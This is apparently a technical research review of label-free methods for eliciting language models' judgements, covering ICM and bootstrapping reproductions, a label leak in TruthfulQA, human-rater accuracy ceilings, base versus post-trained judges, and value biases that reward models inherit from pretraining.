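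The wording of the task probably helps. Someone replicating Wen and colleagues' method reported, in a comment under their announcement of it, that consistency and prompt words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" seemed to matter much more than mutual predictability. The report is informal, but such words do indicate which end of the scale is good.

### When coherent labels are wrong

A labelling can also be coherent and false without being reversed. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the rest split evenly among four other combinations, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise is less popular than mustard on burgers, by 30% to 35%, and less popular than ketchup on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers, so it is the most coherent.

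Choosing labels for coherence can therefore override the model's judgement of individual items. This improves the labels if the model's mistakes are scattered and its correct answers support one another, but makes them worse if the mistakes have a common source, such as a popular theory that is wrong in the same way everywhere. Qiu and colleagues state that for the method to succeed, the true labelling must be more probable under the pretrained model than labellings drawn from that model are on average. Nobody can check this condition without labels.

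They also prove a lower bound on accuracy for labels chosen by a combination of coherence and agreement with known answers. With probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = −2χ(true labelling) + log₂ e

N is the number of known answers, so the bound gives no guarantee when there are none. It is also loose. If there are 100 examples and the model gives each true label a probability of 90%, guaranteeing 90% accuracy with 95% confidence would take more than 7,000 known answers, far more than the number of examples. The case for using coherence alone depends on a conjecture that pretraining has already supplied the equivalent of those answers. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that improving a lower bound is different from being the best method in practice.

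Their experiments gave mixed results. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to applied maths questions and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher log-probabilities, but within groups of about five related questions, the honest solutions raised one another's probability more. In the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, with its other answers in view. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis began to sound like a meditation. Although the researchers call this set-up lightly cherry-picked, the answers became more alike without becoming better explanations.

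### Accuracy on four tasks

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on ICM's labels and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on reference labels and on labels from GPT-4o. For the GPT-4o labels, they took a majority vote over ten samples. The percentages are accuracy on new examples, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Model size | Training / test examples | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
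|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, checking maths solutions | 8B | 2,560 / 2,971 | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA, spotting misconceptions | 70B | 2,560 / 1,000 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca, comparing chat responses | 70B | 2,048 / 933 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

The reference labels for the first two tasks are golden labels, and ICM came within about a point of them. The GSM8K labels also depend on a model, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the intermediate steps of each solution against the official ones.

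The reference labels for Alpaca are weaker because only one person judged each training pair, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. ICM's lead of 2.5 points therefore shows that its labels were at least as useful as one person's judgement, but not that they would match carefully collected preferences. With so few test pairs, chance could explain part of the lead.

Model size mattered too. With the 8B model, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels on TruthfulQA.

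Wen and colleagues also tested models on picking which of two blog posts a man had written, a task people find hard. Models with ICM labels scored 79.7%, and those with golden labels 80.5%. Five hired annotators scored 60% on 100 test pairs, with an uncertainty of about five points either way. But Shrivastava and colleagues got roughly 75% from a plain prompt, so most of the models' lead over people was there before any search for labels.

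Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of results so close to those from training on real labels. They repeated the experiments on several datasets, ran the algorithm on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and had one co-author reproduce the findings with separate code on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model.

As expected, the method fails on some tasks, such as guessing one person's fondness for poems about the sun. The researchers also used the method to train reward models for Claude.

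### Testing the parts

If the models simply tolerate wrong labels, any labels of similar accuracy should work as well as ICM's. To test this, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels with the same accuracy but with the errors placed at random. ICM's labels always worked substantially better as examples in a prompt.

Mahbub and colleagues found the same on surveys of political and social opinion. They used ICM to predict the typical answers of people in particular countries or political groups, then gave those answers to a chat model as examples. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did about eight points worse on both survey datasets. On the survey that compared countries, the less coherent labels did no better than giving the model no examples.

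They conclude that coherence matters more than the accuracy of individual labels. The experiments do show that two equally accurate sets of labels can differ greatly in usefulness, but a simpler explanation is that ICM's errors probably fall mostly on borderline cases, where the wrong label looks reasonable. Random errors also fall on obvious cases, and an example that marks 2 + 2 = 5 as True is much more confusing. Any labels from the model's own predictions should have this advantage, whether or not a search has made them coherent. Neither group compared ICM's labels with equally accurate predictions from a simpler method.

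When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label. The Alpaca data contains both "A is better" and "B is better" for each pair of responses, so the rule normally prevents this by forcing half the labels to be True and half False. Wen and colleagues still consider mutual predictability more important, because removing the rules often left the best runs as good as before and mainly made bad runs more common.

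### Simpler methods do almost as well

Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM apart to see which pieces were needed. Random labels in the prompt already gave much of the improvement. They then tried bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next:

1. Ask the model for verdicts on a random batch of examples, with no examples in the prompt.
2. Put eight of those predictions, four True and four False, in a prompt, and use it to label a new batch.
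3. Repeat with more of the new predictions in the prompt, usually 32 or 128.

Bootstrapping never computes a score for the whole set or undoes a bad step. The researchers combined it with a quick way to enforce consistency. For each maths problem, they found the solution the model was most confident in, marked it and any others with the same final answer True, and marked the rest False. If the model rated every solution more likely False than True, they marked them all False. For chat responses, they marked the higher-scoring of the two opposite claims True.

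Putting labels from consistent bootstrapping in the prompt recovered between 83% and 100% of the gap between using no examples and using golden labels, depending on the dataset. For fine-tuning, the model labeled 512 examples, trained on them, and then labeled the next 512. This recovered between 91% and 99% of the gap. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with consistency enforced worked almost as well as fine-tuning on golden labels.

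They also tested whether starting with easy examples helps, which ICM's acceptance rule would encourage. They kept only the 64 most confident True and 64 most confident False predictions from each round. This improved first-round results on TruthfulQA, but after more rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

Qiu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the similarity. If a model labels examples one after another, with its earlier labels in the prompt, and samples each label at its ordinary probability, its chance of producing a given set of labels is approximately proportional to that set's coherence. Bootstrapping would then favour coherent labels without calculating their coherence.

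The larger-scale version of ICM is close to bootstrapping. Wen and colleagues designed it because long examples won't all fit in one prompt. It starts with the model's zero-shot labels for every example, which they had warned could trap the original search. It then splits the examples into several parts and relabels each part using the model fine-tuned on the others. Finally, it resolves contradictions in favor of the most confident prediction. Unlike the original search, it has no temperature and no accept-or-reject step.

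A mentor of the follow-up project had welcomed the original results in the comments under Wen and colleagues' announcement. After the follow-up experiments, the mentor added a note there expressing more doubt that mutual predictability was "load-bearing". An earlier attempt to use the idea to train probes also became less appealing, because Shrivastava and colleagues found that such a probe did about as well as CCS.

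The main finding still holds. Two research groups, using different methods, have now obtained most of the benefit of a couple of thousand correct labels on these datasets without having any. The case for ICM's particular search is much weaker. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ICM, because its published results came from prompts with the stray space at the end, and better prompts might have raised them. But simple methods already recovered over 90% of the gap by fine-tuning, so ICM had little room to improve on them.

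### More data, and a leak in TruthfulQA

The match with golden labels also depends on the amount of data. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on golden labels gained roughly another 10 points. The label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once at the start prevented the collapse but did no better than training on the small set.

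They think a larger training run teaches the model something new, and that labels from its own predictions can't. If so, a method that matches golden labels on 2,000 examples matches them at the stage when they mostly show the model what the task is. They didn't run ICM itself at the larger size, so it might do better, but there's no obvious reason to expect that.

Shrivastava and colleagues found a separate problem with the TruthfulQA experiments, which used the golden labels to build a stronger rule than the one in Anthropic's summary. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. The summary's rule, that two different answers can't both be correct, needs no knowledge of which answers are right.

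One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. Four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and all four have the same golden label. A model can mark London False because it hosts the British government, and the rule then makes the other three False as well, including Saint Petersburg, which the model might otherwise have marked True. The search could reach the same labels even if the model were uncertain about London, because marking four contradictory answers True would score poorly.

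Wen and colleagues deleted the labels from the data file in one of their checks, but that wouldn't have removed this information if the groupings stayed in the file. Nobody has reported how much of the 90.9% depends on this information. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule to make their results comparable, so their consistent methods benefited too. The results on maths, chat responses and blog posts don't have this leak.

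### Failed runs and the cost of the search

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM with its released code, after confirming the settings with the original researchers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them they had run into similar problems.

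A final accuracy of 46% on 256 examples is close to chance. If the search had simply reversed its earlier good labels, accuracy would have been about 25%, so it seems to have lost the pattern altogether. Stopping early would have preserved the earlier accuracy, but knowing when to stop would have required the correct labels.

Qiu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their own algorithm, which repeatedly rewrites a model's answers to make them more coherent. They tested it with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, on sets of 100 GSM8K problems. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. Some of that difference is luck, since the highest of 40 noisy scores tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Some early runs collapsed, and the researchers reduced this problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original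 prompt.

ICM has worked in other tests, despite the failed reproductions. Mahbub and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the original paper, used it with nearly the same settings on Llama 3.1 70B. On the survey that compared countries, a chat model given ICM's labels as examples was right 71.7% of the time, against 71.2% with the real survey answers. On a survey of American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Across six models and four datasets, ICM's labels usually gave most of the improvement that real labels did. With the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, however, they were worse than no examples on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues did not compare ICM with bootstrapping.

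One result from Mahbub and colleagues suggests that the search can be unstable. For Nigeria, adding one human answer to each of four searches raised accuracy by 33 points, to 70%. They see this as a sign that a little human feedback helps a lot when it targets the questions the model is least sure about. But they ran these searches from a single random seed, so part of the improvement may have come from the search reaching a very different set of labels for reasons largely unrelated to the added answer.

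ICM also takes a lot of compute. Scoring a set of n labels takes n runs of the model, because each label needs its own prompt containing all the others. Labels are added one at a time and the growing set is rescored, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of examples. Wen and colleagues report needing about two to four steps per label. An early version of their paper called these steps forward passes, which made the method appear to need far less compute than it does. At two steps per label and an average set size of 128, 256 examples need about 256 × 2 × 128, or 65,000, runs of the model. 512 examples would need about 260,000.

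Shrivastava and colleagues took hours to run an ICM search over 256 examples with the 70B model on four H200 graphics processors. Bootstrapping, with up to 128 examples in the prompt, labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues later used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it was faster and its labels were about as accurate.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

GSM8K and TruthfulQA are public, so their answers may have been in Llama's pretraining text. If they were, the search might be recovering memorised answers rather than drawing out the model's judgement. Wen and colleagues can't inspect that text, but they give four reasons to worry less.

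The base models do badly when asked directly, scoring about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K. This is only weak evidence that they haven't memorised the answers, because a stray space in the prompts may have lowered the scores, and a poor prompt can hide memorised answers just as it hides other knowledge.

Their second reason is that they turned the questions into True/False tasks, which look different from the originals. But a model that has memorized 18 as the answer to a maths problem can still use it to label a solution that ends in 20 as False.

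The third concerns the choice of models. The researchers attribute Qwen models' gains from random rewards to leaked test data, and Llama models don't show such gains. This suggests that Llama hasn't heavily memorised test data, though it isn't a direct test of these two datasets.

Their last reason is the best. ICM also worked on private Anthropic data that wasn't in the pretraining text of Claude 4 Sonnet, the model they used. Memorised answers can't explain that result, but we learn little from it about how much memorisation contributed to the scores on the public benchmarks.

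## Comparison with human raters, chat models and trained reward models

When two people disagree about which response is better, no judge can match both of them, so even the best possible judge scores below 100% on human preference labels. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes picked the preferred HH-RLHF response only 57% to 62% of the time. Raters reportedly agree on about 63% of those pairs, so the researchers consider the probes close to the highest achievable accuracy.

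### How high the ceiling is

The ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. For a given pair, let q be the share of raters who choose the more popular response, and let d = q − 1/2. Two random raters agree if both choose that response or both choose the other one:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)² = 1/2 + 2d²

A judge can do no better than pick the response most raters prefer. This matches a random rater's choice with probability 1/2 + d, where d is the majority's share minus one half. Two random raters agree with probability 1/2 + 2d², so their agreement rate determines the average of d², but the judge's maximum agreement with raters depends on the average of d. If two raters agree 63% of the time, the average of d² is 0.065.

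Since d is never more than 1/2, d² is never more than d/2. The average of d is therefore at least 2 × 0.065 = 0.13, so the ceiling is at least 63%. It is exactly 63% if raters are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 74%.

The average of d also can't be more than the square root of the average of d², which is 0.255. That gives a ceiling of 75.5%, which is reached if raters split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair.

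The best linear probe on a pretrained model scored 61.5%, or 11.5 points above guessing. That is 88% of the possible improvement if the highest achievable accuracy is 63%, but only 45% if it is 75.5%. The ceiling would be 63% only in an unusual dataset where raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. If the share of raters in the majority varied evenly from 50% to 94% across pairs, raters would still agree with each other 63% of the time, and the ceiling would be about 72%.

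Kirin's corrected networks also provide direct evidence against a ceiling of 63%. They scored between 64.7% and 65.6% on 8,000 held-out HH-RLHF pairs, with a standard error of about half a point. If the 63% figure is right for those pairs, a judge can exceed it. The probes may well have found a real preference signal, but the rater agreement doesn't show that they found most of it.

The calculation also assumes that both raters come from the same pool. If the 63% came from comparing a company's researchers with its hired raters, the hired raters might agree with one another more often than that, which would make their labels easier to predict.

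The best possible judge agrees with a majority vote more often than with a single rater. If raters split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair, it matches one rater 75.5% of the time and the majority of three 85% of the time. So the 68.0% that ICM's labels gave on Alpaca, where four people voted on each test pair, isn't directly comparable with a probe's score on HH-RLHF.

### Agreement with people and with chat models

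Galatolo and Beloucif also asked instruction-tuned models to choose between the responses, and trained a classifier, in effect a small reward model, on the same 500 labels as the probe. The figures are pairwise accuracies, with the source of the labels in brackets:

| Judge | HH-RLHF (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Nectar (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B, prompted | 47.2 | 71.2 | 89.9 |
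| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 51.2 | 63.4 | 85.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, prompted | 49.6 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, probe | 57.7 | 62.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, trained classifier | 56.5 | 57.2 | 85.5 |

The larger chat models did well on labels from another chat model, but no better than guessing on labels from people. The 14-billion-parameter model's failure on human labels is a little suspicious, because a probe on a much smaller model can partly predict them, so a better prompt might help. Still, a high score on GPT-4's labels is clearly poor evidence of agreement with people. The probe and the classifier did about equally well on human labels, so with only 500 examples, training a reward model was no better there than using a probe on the pretrained activations.

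Allowing ties makes accuracy harder to interpret. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. Annotators compared the responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie. The researchers then tested twelve prompted judges, all post-trained.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge, at 68.8%. But always giving the most common label scored 66.0%, higher than the other eleven judges, mostly because ties made up 94.6% of the safety judgements and 72.4% of those on truthfulness. Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to A, B and tie however often each occurs, separates the judges from this baseline much better. Gemini scored 49.4 and the baseline scored 28.3.

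Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer responses more often than people did. In nine of the twelve cases where Mikhailov and colleagues could test for it, judges also favoured responses from their own model family. Combining several judges' votes did no better than using the best judge alone, as one would expect if the judges share many of their mistakes.

### The same models before and after post-training

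None of these comparisons isolates the effect of post-training on a judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) does, by testing two families of 7-billion-parameter models at successive stages of training. The OLMo-2 versions are the base model, the model fine-tuned on example answers (SFT), the model then trained on preference pairs (DPO), and the final model. Zephyr, which starts from the base model Mistral-7B, has only the first three stages.

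The judges compared very short stories. The researchers measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" after the words "The more creative response is Response" and averaged the results over both orders of the stories. They also ran a version meant to ask which story was "better", but a coding error made the prompt read "The more better response is Response".

Before measuring anyone's taste, they checked that the judges could recognise a story at all. Each judge saw 60 stories paired with the same words in random order, and had to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time. These are the percentages:

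| Training stage | OLMo-2, "more creative" | Zephyr, "more creative" | OLMo-2, "better" | Zephyr, "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 95 | 88 | 100 | 97 |
| SFT | 47 | 13 | 97 | 88 |
| DPO | 47 | 40 | 98 | 98 |
| Final | 48 | – | 98 | – |

The base models passed with both "creative" and "better" in the prompt, while every trained model failed with "creative". Most of the trained models answered "A" whichever order the texts were in. Zephyr SFT confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". Using the models' own chat format didn't help the two SFT judges, but changing "creative" to "better" did. Correcting the grammar of the "better" prompt made little difference for OLMo-2 SFT and raised Zephyr SFT from 88% to 97%.

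This is a good result for base models, but the standard is low. A further check tested whether the judges could detect that a story answered a different prompt, the kind of mismatch a reward model has to detect constantly. None of them scored above 70% when asked which story was better.

In the main experiment, each judge compared 200 pairs of intact stories by the other family's models. The researchers fitted a simple formula for the probability of choosing story x over story y:

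P(x) = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

A story's surprise is minus its average log-probability per token, so b measures the effect of predictability and c the effect of length.

Training increased the effect of length in both families. Assuming the researchers used natural logarithms, doubling a story's length raised its chance of being chosen as more creative by 0.3 percentage points for the OLMo-2 base model and 7.5 for the final one. For Zephyr, the effect rose from 8 points to 14. When the models chose the "better" story instead, Zephyr's preference for longer stories grew from 5 points to 12, but OLMo-2 preferred shorter ones, and that preference grew from 5 points to 11. A correction for length that improves one model's judgments could therefore make another's worse. Some of the longest stories stopped mid-sentence because the researchers capped their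 length, which may have affected these figures.

The display order mattered more after training too. On questions about creativity, the OLMo-2 base model's probabilities differed by 0.15 on average between the two orders, and the final model's by 0.37. For Zephyr, the difference rose from 0.15 to 0.21, after a small dip at the SFT stage.

Nik Khah and Bahreini mainly tested whether training makes a judge prefer predictable writing. Training made the models' own writing more predictable, by 7% to 9% per token for OLMo-2 and about 24% for Zephyr, as measured by the other family's base model. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, training did not raise any model's estimated preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point. The uncertainty is large because the study used only ten story prompts, and an increase of around 5 points remains possible on the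 pairs that differed most.

A log-probability reward is always higher for the more probable text. At least on stories, asking a base model for a verdict measures something else. A typical difference in the OLMo-2 base model's own average log-probability per token shifted its choice of the better story by only 2.6 points, and for Mistral-7B the shift was about zero.

Nobody rated these 200 pairs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the base models had better taste than their trained versions. The experiment does show that post-training can damage a judgement the base model could already make, and that changing one word in the prompt can hide or reveal the damage.

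### Base models and written rubrics

Asking the models in a different way gave nearly the opposite result. In an appendix to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher and colleagues had base and instruction-tuned models score texts against 24 written criteria. They did this for three outcomes: whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a US agency responded to a public comment on a proposed rule, and whether readers upvoted a story.

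They included a scrambled-text check here as well, comparing the average scores of 30 real texts with those of 30 jumbles of words. They report both the check and the predictions as AUC, which is the chance that a random text from the group that should score higher does so. Guessing gives 0.5, and they required 0.80 on the check. To predict the outcomes, they fitted a small model that combined the 24 scores, using labels. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B:

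| Outcome | Check, base | Check, tuned | Prediction, base | Prediction, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper accepted | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.559 | 0.663 |
| Agency responded | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.602 | 0.650 |
| Story upvoted | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.564 | 0.642 |

The base model failed all three checks, and the tuned model passed them. On agency comments, the base model's average score did not distinguish real comments from jumbled text, but its scores somewhat predicted which comments got a response. Those scores probably reflected something superficial.

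The researchers concluded that base models of this size cannot judge text against a rubric. Rewriting the instructions to suit each model, without using labels, improved the base Gemma model's predictions by at most 0.01. The tuned model may just be better at following a rubric, so the researchers don't treat the gap between it and the base model as evidence that post-training teaches a field's preferences.

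The results for Llama-3.1-8B are less clear-cut. The base version gave only 0 or 10 when it wrote out its scores, but these scores still separated real texts from jumbles with AUCs of 0.99, 0.78 and 0.94. When the researchers instead read the probabilities of the possible scores, the base version predicted story upvotes about as well as the tuned one (0.603 against 0.599), but did worse on the other two outcomes by 0.07 to 0.08.

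The two studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but differences between the tasks would explain the contrast. To choose between two stories, a base model only has to predict the next letter of a simple document, and any tendency to score everything high or low cancels out. Scoring a text on "every inference warranted, no jumps" requires it to apply an unfamiliar instruction and use a numerical scale consistently. Someone using a base model as a judge should probably ask for comparisons in plain words and leave detailed rubrics to chat models.

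### What written criteria leave out

Even a chat model that applies a rubric well can only judge what the rubric covers. The main part of the Stanford study measures how fully written criteria can capture people's actual preferences. Its dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, grouped into 42 prediction tasks in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements, which include votes, prizes, editors' choices and decisions to accept or reject a text, weren't made for research.

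For each task, the researchers used several algorithms to search labelled examples for criteria that predicted the outcome. Computer programs checked some of the criteria, and a chat model scored the rest. They compared these predictions with those of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, after fine-tuning it directly on texts and outcomes. (For some tasks, the best trained model saw the criteria scores as well.) The share of predictable preference that the criteria captured is

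share = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of trained model − 0.5)

For story upvotes, this is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%. The study gives both figures for 28 tasks, including these:

| Task | Written criteria | Trained model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions matching an official contest approach | 0.772 | 0.785 | 95% |
| Accepted answers on Stack Overflow | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
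| Upvoted jokes | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes on maths answers | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Papers accepted at ICLR | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Highly cited papers | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Upvoted stories | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

On average, the criteria captured at least 85% in each of coding, maths, law and journalism, and about 61% in academic peer review and fiction. They did best on experts' selections and worst on popular votes.

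When the criteria and the trained model picked different papers from the same group, the trained model's pick was the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria's. For accepted maths answers, the ratio was only 1.4 to 1. The trained model picked better in 13 of the 16 tasks where the researchers could run this test.

These criteria were selected and weighted using labels. A rubric that someone writes from scratch will probably capture less, which is a problem for methods like Constitutional AI.

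The researchers also asked the chat model to predict the outcome without giving it any criteria. It scored 0.835 on citations, far better than the criteria did, but its training data may have shown which papers became famous. It scored 0.724 on jokes, about the same as the criteria, and 0.607 on stories, worse than the criteria. On ICLR decisions, 74% of its answers were unusable. So the limits of written criteria don't necessarily apply to a judge asked for an overall verdict, but overall verdicts weren't reliably better.

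Some of what the criteria miss can be put into words. In another test, the chat model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how popular it was. A model trained on the full stories outperformed the criteria, and one trained only on the descriptions kept 77% of that advantage. Apparently, much of what readers like is easy to describe in a particular story but hard to turn into a general rule.

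The trained models partly learned patterns unrelated to taste. Data about when and where a story appeared predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the model given the story's text. Accounting for this data reduced the trained model's lead over the criteria from 0.097 to 0.037. On ICLR decisions, removing everything associated with known confounders lowered the trained model's score to 0.654, slightly below that of the criteria. This correction removes too much, because it also discards real quality that correlates with a confounder such as length. But a trained model's extra accuracy is useful in a reward only if it comes from the writing, since a policy can't improve a story by learning to resemble stories that tend to be posted at a good time of day.

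### Trained reward models keep some of the base model's values

Training on human preferences also leaves some of the base model's own preferences in place. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. Earlier work had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, by having them score answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

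To test this systematically, the researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question. This finds the highest-scoring one-word answer without depending on which answers happen to be sampled. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They then looked up the scores of words that psychologists had classified under either agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "love" and "friends".

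On questions about good things, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. On questions about bad things, the pattern reversed. Of the ten words each model ranked highest, the Gemma models averaged five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency.

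The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to these words, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. So it was there before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the biggest differences between the two families' instruction-tuned models across all the tokens they share. The obvious measure is the difference in log-probability, but this is often largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the token's average probability:

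score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability under Gemma and q is the probability under Llama. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much bigger difference in log-probability but scores almost zero. In the comparison of the two small models on the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap tended to be wider for larger models.

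Human preference data reduced the difference in values slowly when the researchers trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Lambert estimates that each human preference costs a dollar or more, so labelling that many would cost roughly $100,000 or more.

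Even after training on 100,000 pairs, reward models built on Qwen differed from both of the others. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group deliberately used a training method that preserved more of the original model.

These experiments are evidence that a reward model trained on human labels is not a neutral standard for testing a base model's judgements. If the reward model was built from the same base model, the two can agree because they share a bias. The experiments compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether "Love" or "Freedom" is closer to what most people would say. Giving one-word answers is also very different from judging an essay.

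Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that reinforcement learning could go significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. This gives developers a practical reason to choose both from the same family, but the reward model will then probably have the same inherited preferences as the policy.

### Results on current benchmarks

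*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes leading models' scores on the original RewardBench as close to saturation. In its replacement, RewardBench 2, a judge must find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. Finding the best of four is also harder than choosing between two. A judge that is right on 92% of pairs would find the best of four about 78% of the time if its errors were independent.

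The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most of its labels concern correctness more than taste, so rater disagreement limits scores less than on HH-RLHF. For example, a program checks whether a response obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u". On factual questions, however, the researchers kept a label only if two language models agreed on it, which could favour judges that make the same mistakes as those two.

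These were some of the leading results when the benchmark came out in June 2025:

| Judge | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompted | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | trained | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | trained | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 |

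Prompted chat models and trained reward models performed about equally well on average, but they had different strengths. None of the 25 judges in the published list is a base model.

Ties, one of the six areas, would be a particularly interesting test of a base model's log-probabilities. Its questions, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. A good judge should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one correct colour to another. A log-probability score would probably favour "red" over "indigo" because "red" is the more common word.

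More recent results don't fill the gap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6, used as a prompted judge, chose correctly on 75% of 100 RewardBench 2 prompts, while a judge called JEV scored 73%. With so few prompts, each figure has a standard error of more than four percentage points, and this wasn't the official evaluation. Despite their similar scores, the two judges differed greatly in how easily a misleading style could sway them.

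On long texts, whether prompted or trained judges do better depends on the subject. Most of the best performers on *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) were trained classifiers, and many strong generative models had middling scores. But on maths reasoning the generative models scored above 90%, while most classifiers scored around 70%. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers prompted general models, models fine-tuned to write judgements and models fine-tuned to output a score, but has no category for base models.

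The closest result to a base-model score on a standard reward benchmark is still the endogenous reward's 70.2% on RM-Bench, but that reward came from an instruction-tuned model. A true base-model score would be easy to produce, because RewardBench 2 already includes a format in which the judge picks one of four labelled responses. A researcher could measure the probability a base model assigns to each of the four letters and average over different orderings of the responses, much as Nik Khah and Bahreini did with pairs of stories.

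## When another feature stands out more than quality

Without labels, a method can only sort examples by features the model already detects. Several features, such as accuracy, length or political slant, might divide the same examples, and the method will tend to use the most salient one, meaning the one that organises the examples most clearly for the model. The main objection to label-free elicitation is that the most salient feature may not be the intended one.

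### A preference nobody stated

Wen and colleagues built one task that their label search, ICM, was bound to fail. They imagined a reader who loves poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept the pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. But they asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

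No label-free method could have done better. If a second person who dislikes poems about the sun gave the model the same poems and prompt, the method would have to produce the same labels for both people. If it were right 70% of the time for one, it would be right 30% of the time for the other. The test therefore shows that nobody can elicit, without labels, a private preference that the prompt doesn't mention. This is a mild limitation, since adding a sentence about the sun to the prompt would probably fix it.

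The poem test doesn't show what happens with errors that many people share. The model had no way to determine the right answers about the poems, so its labels were unrelated to those answers. With a popular misconception, the model may well have the information needed to answer correctly, but the method could pick out the misconception instead. The labels would then be worse than guesses on those questions.

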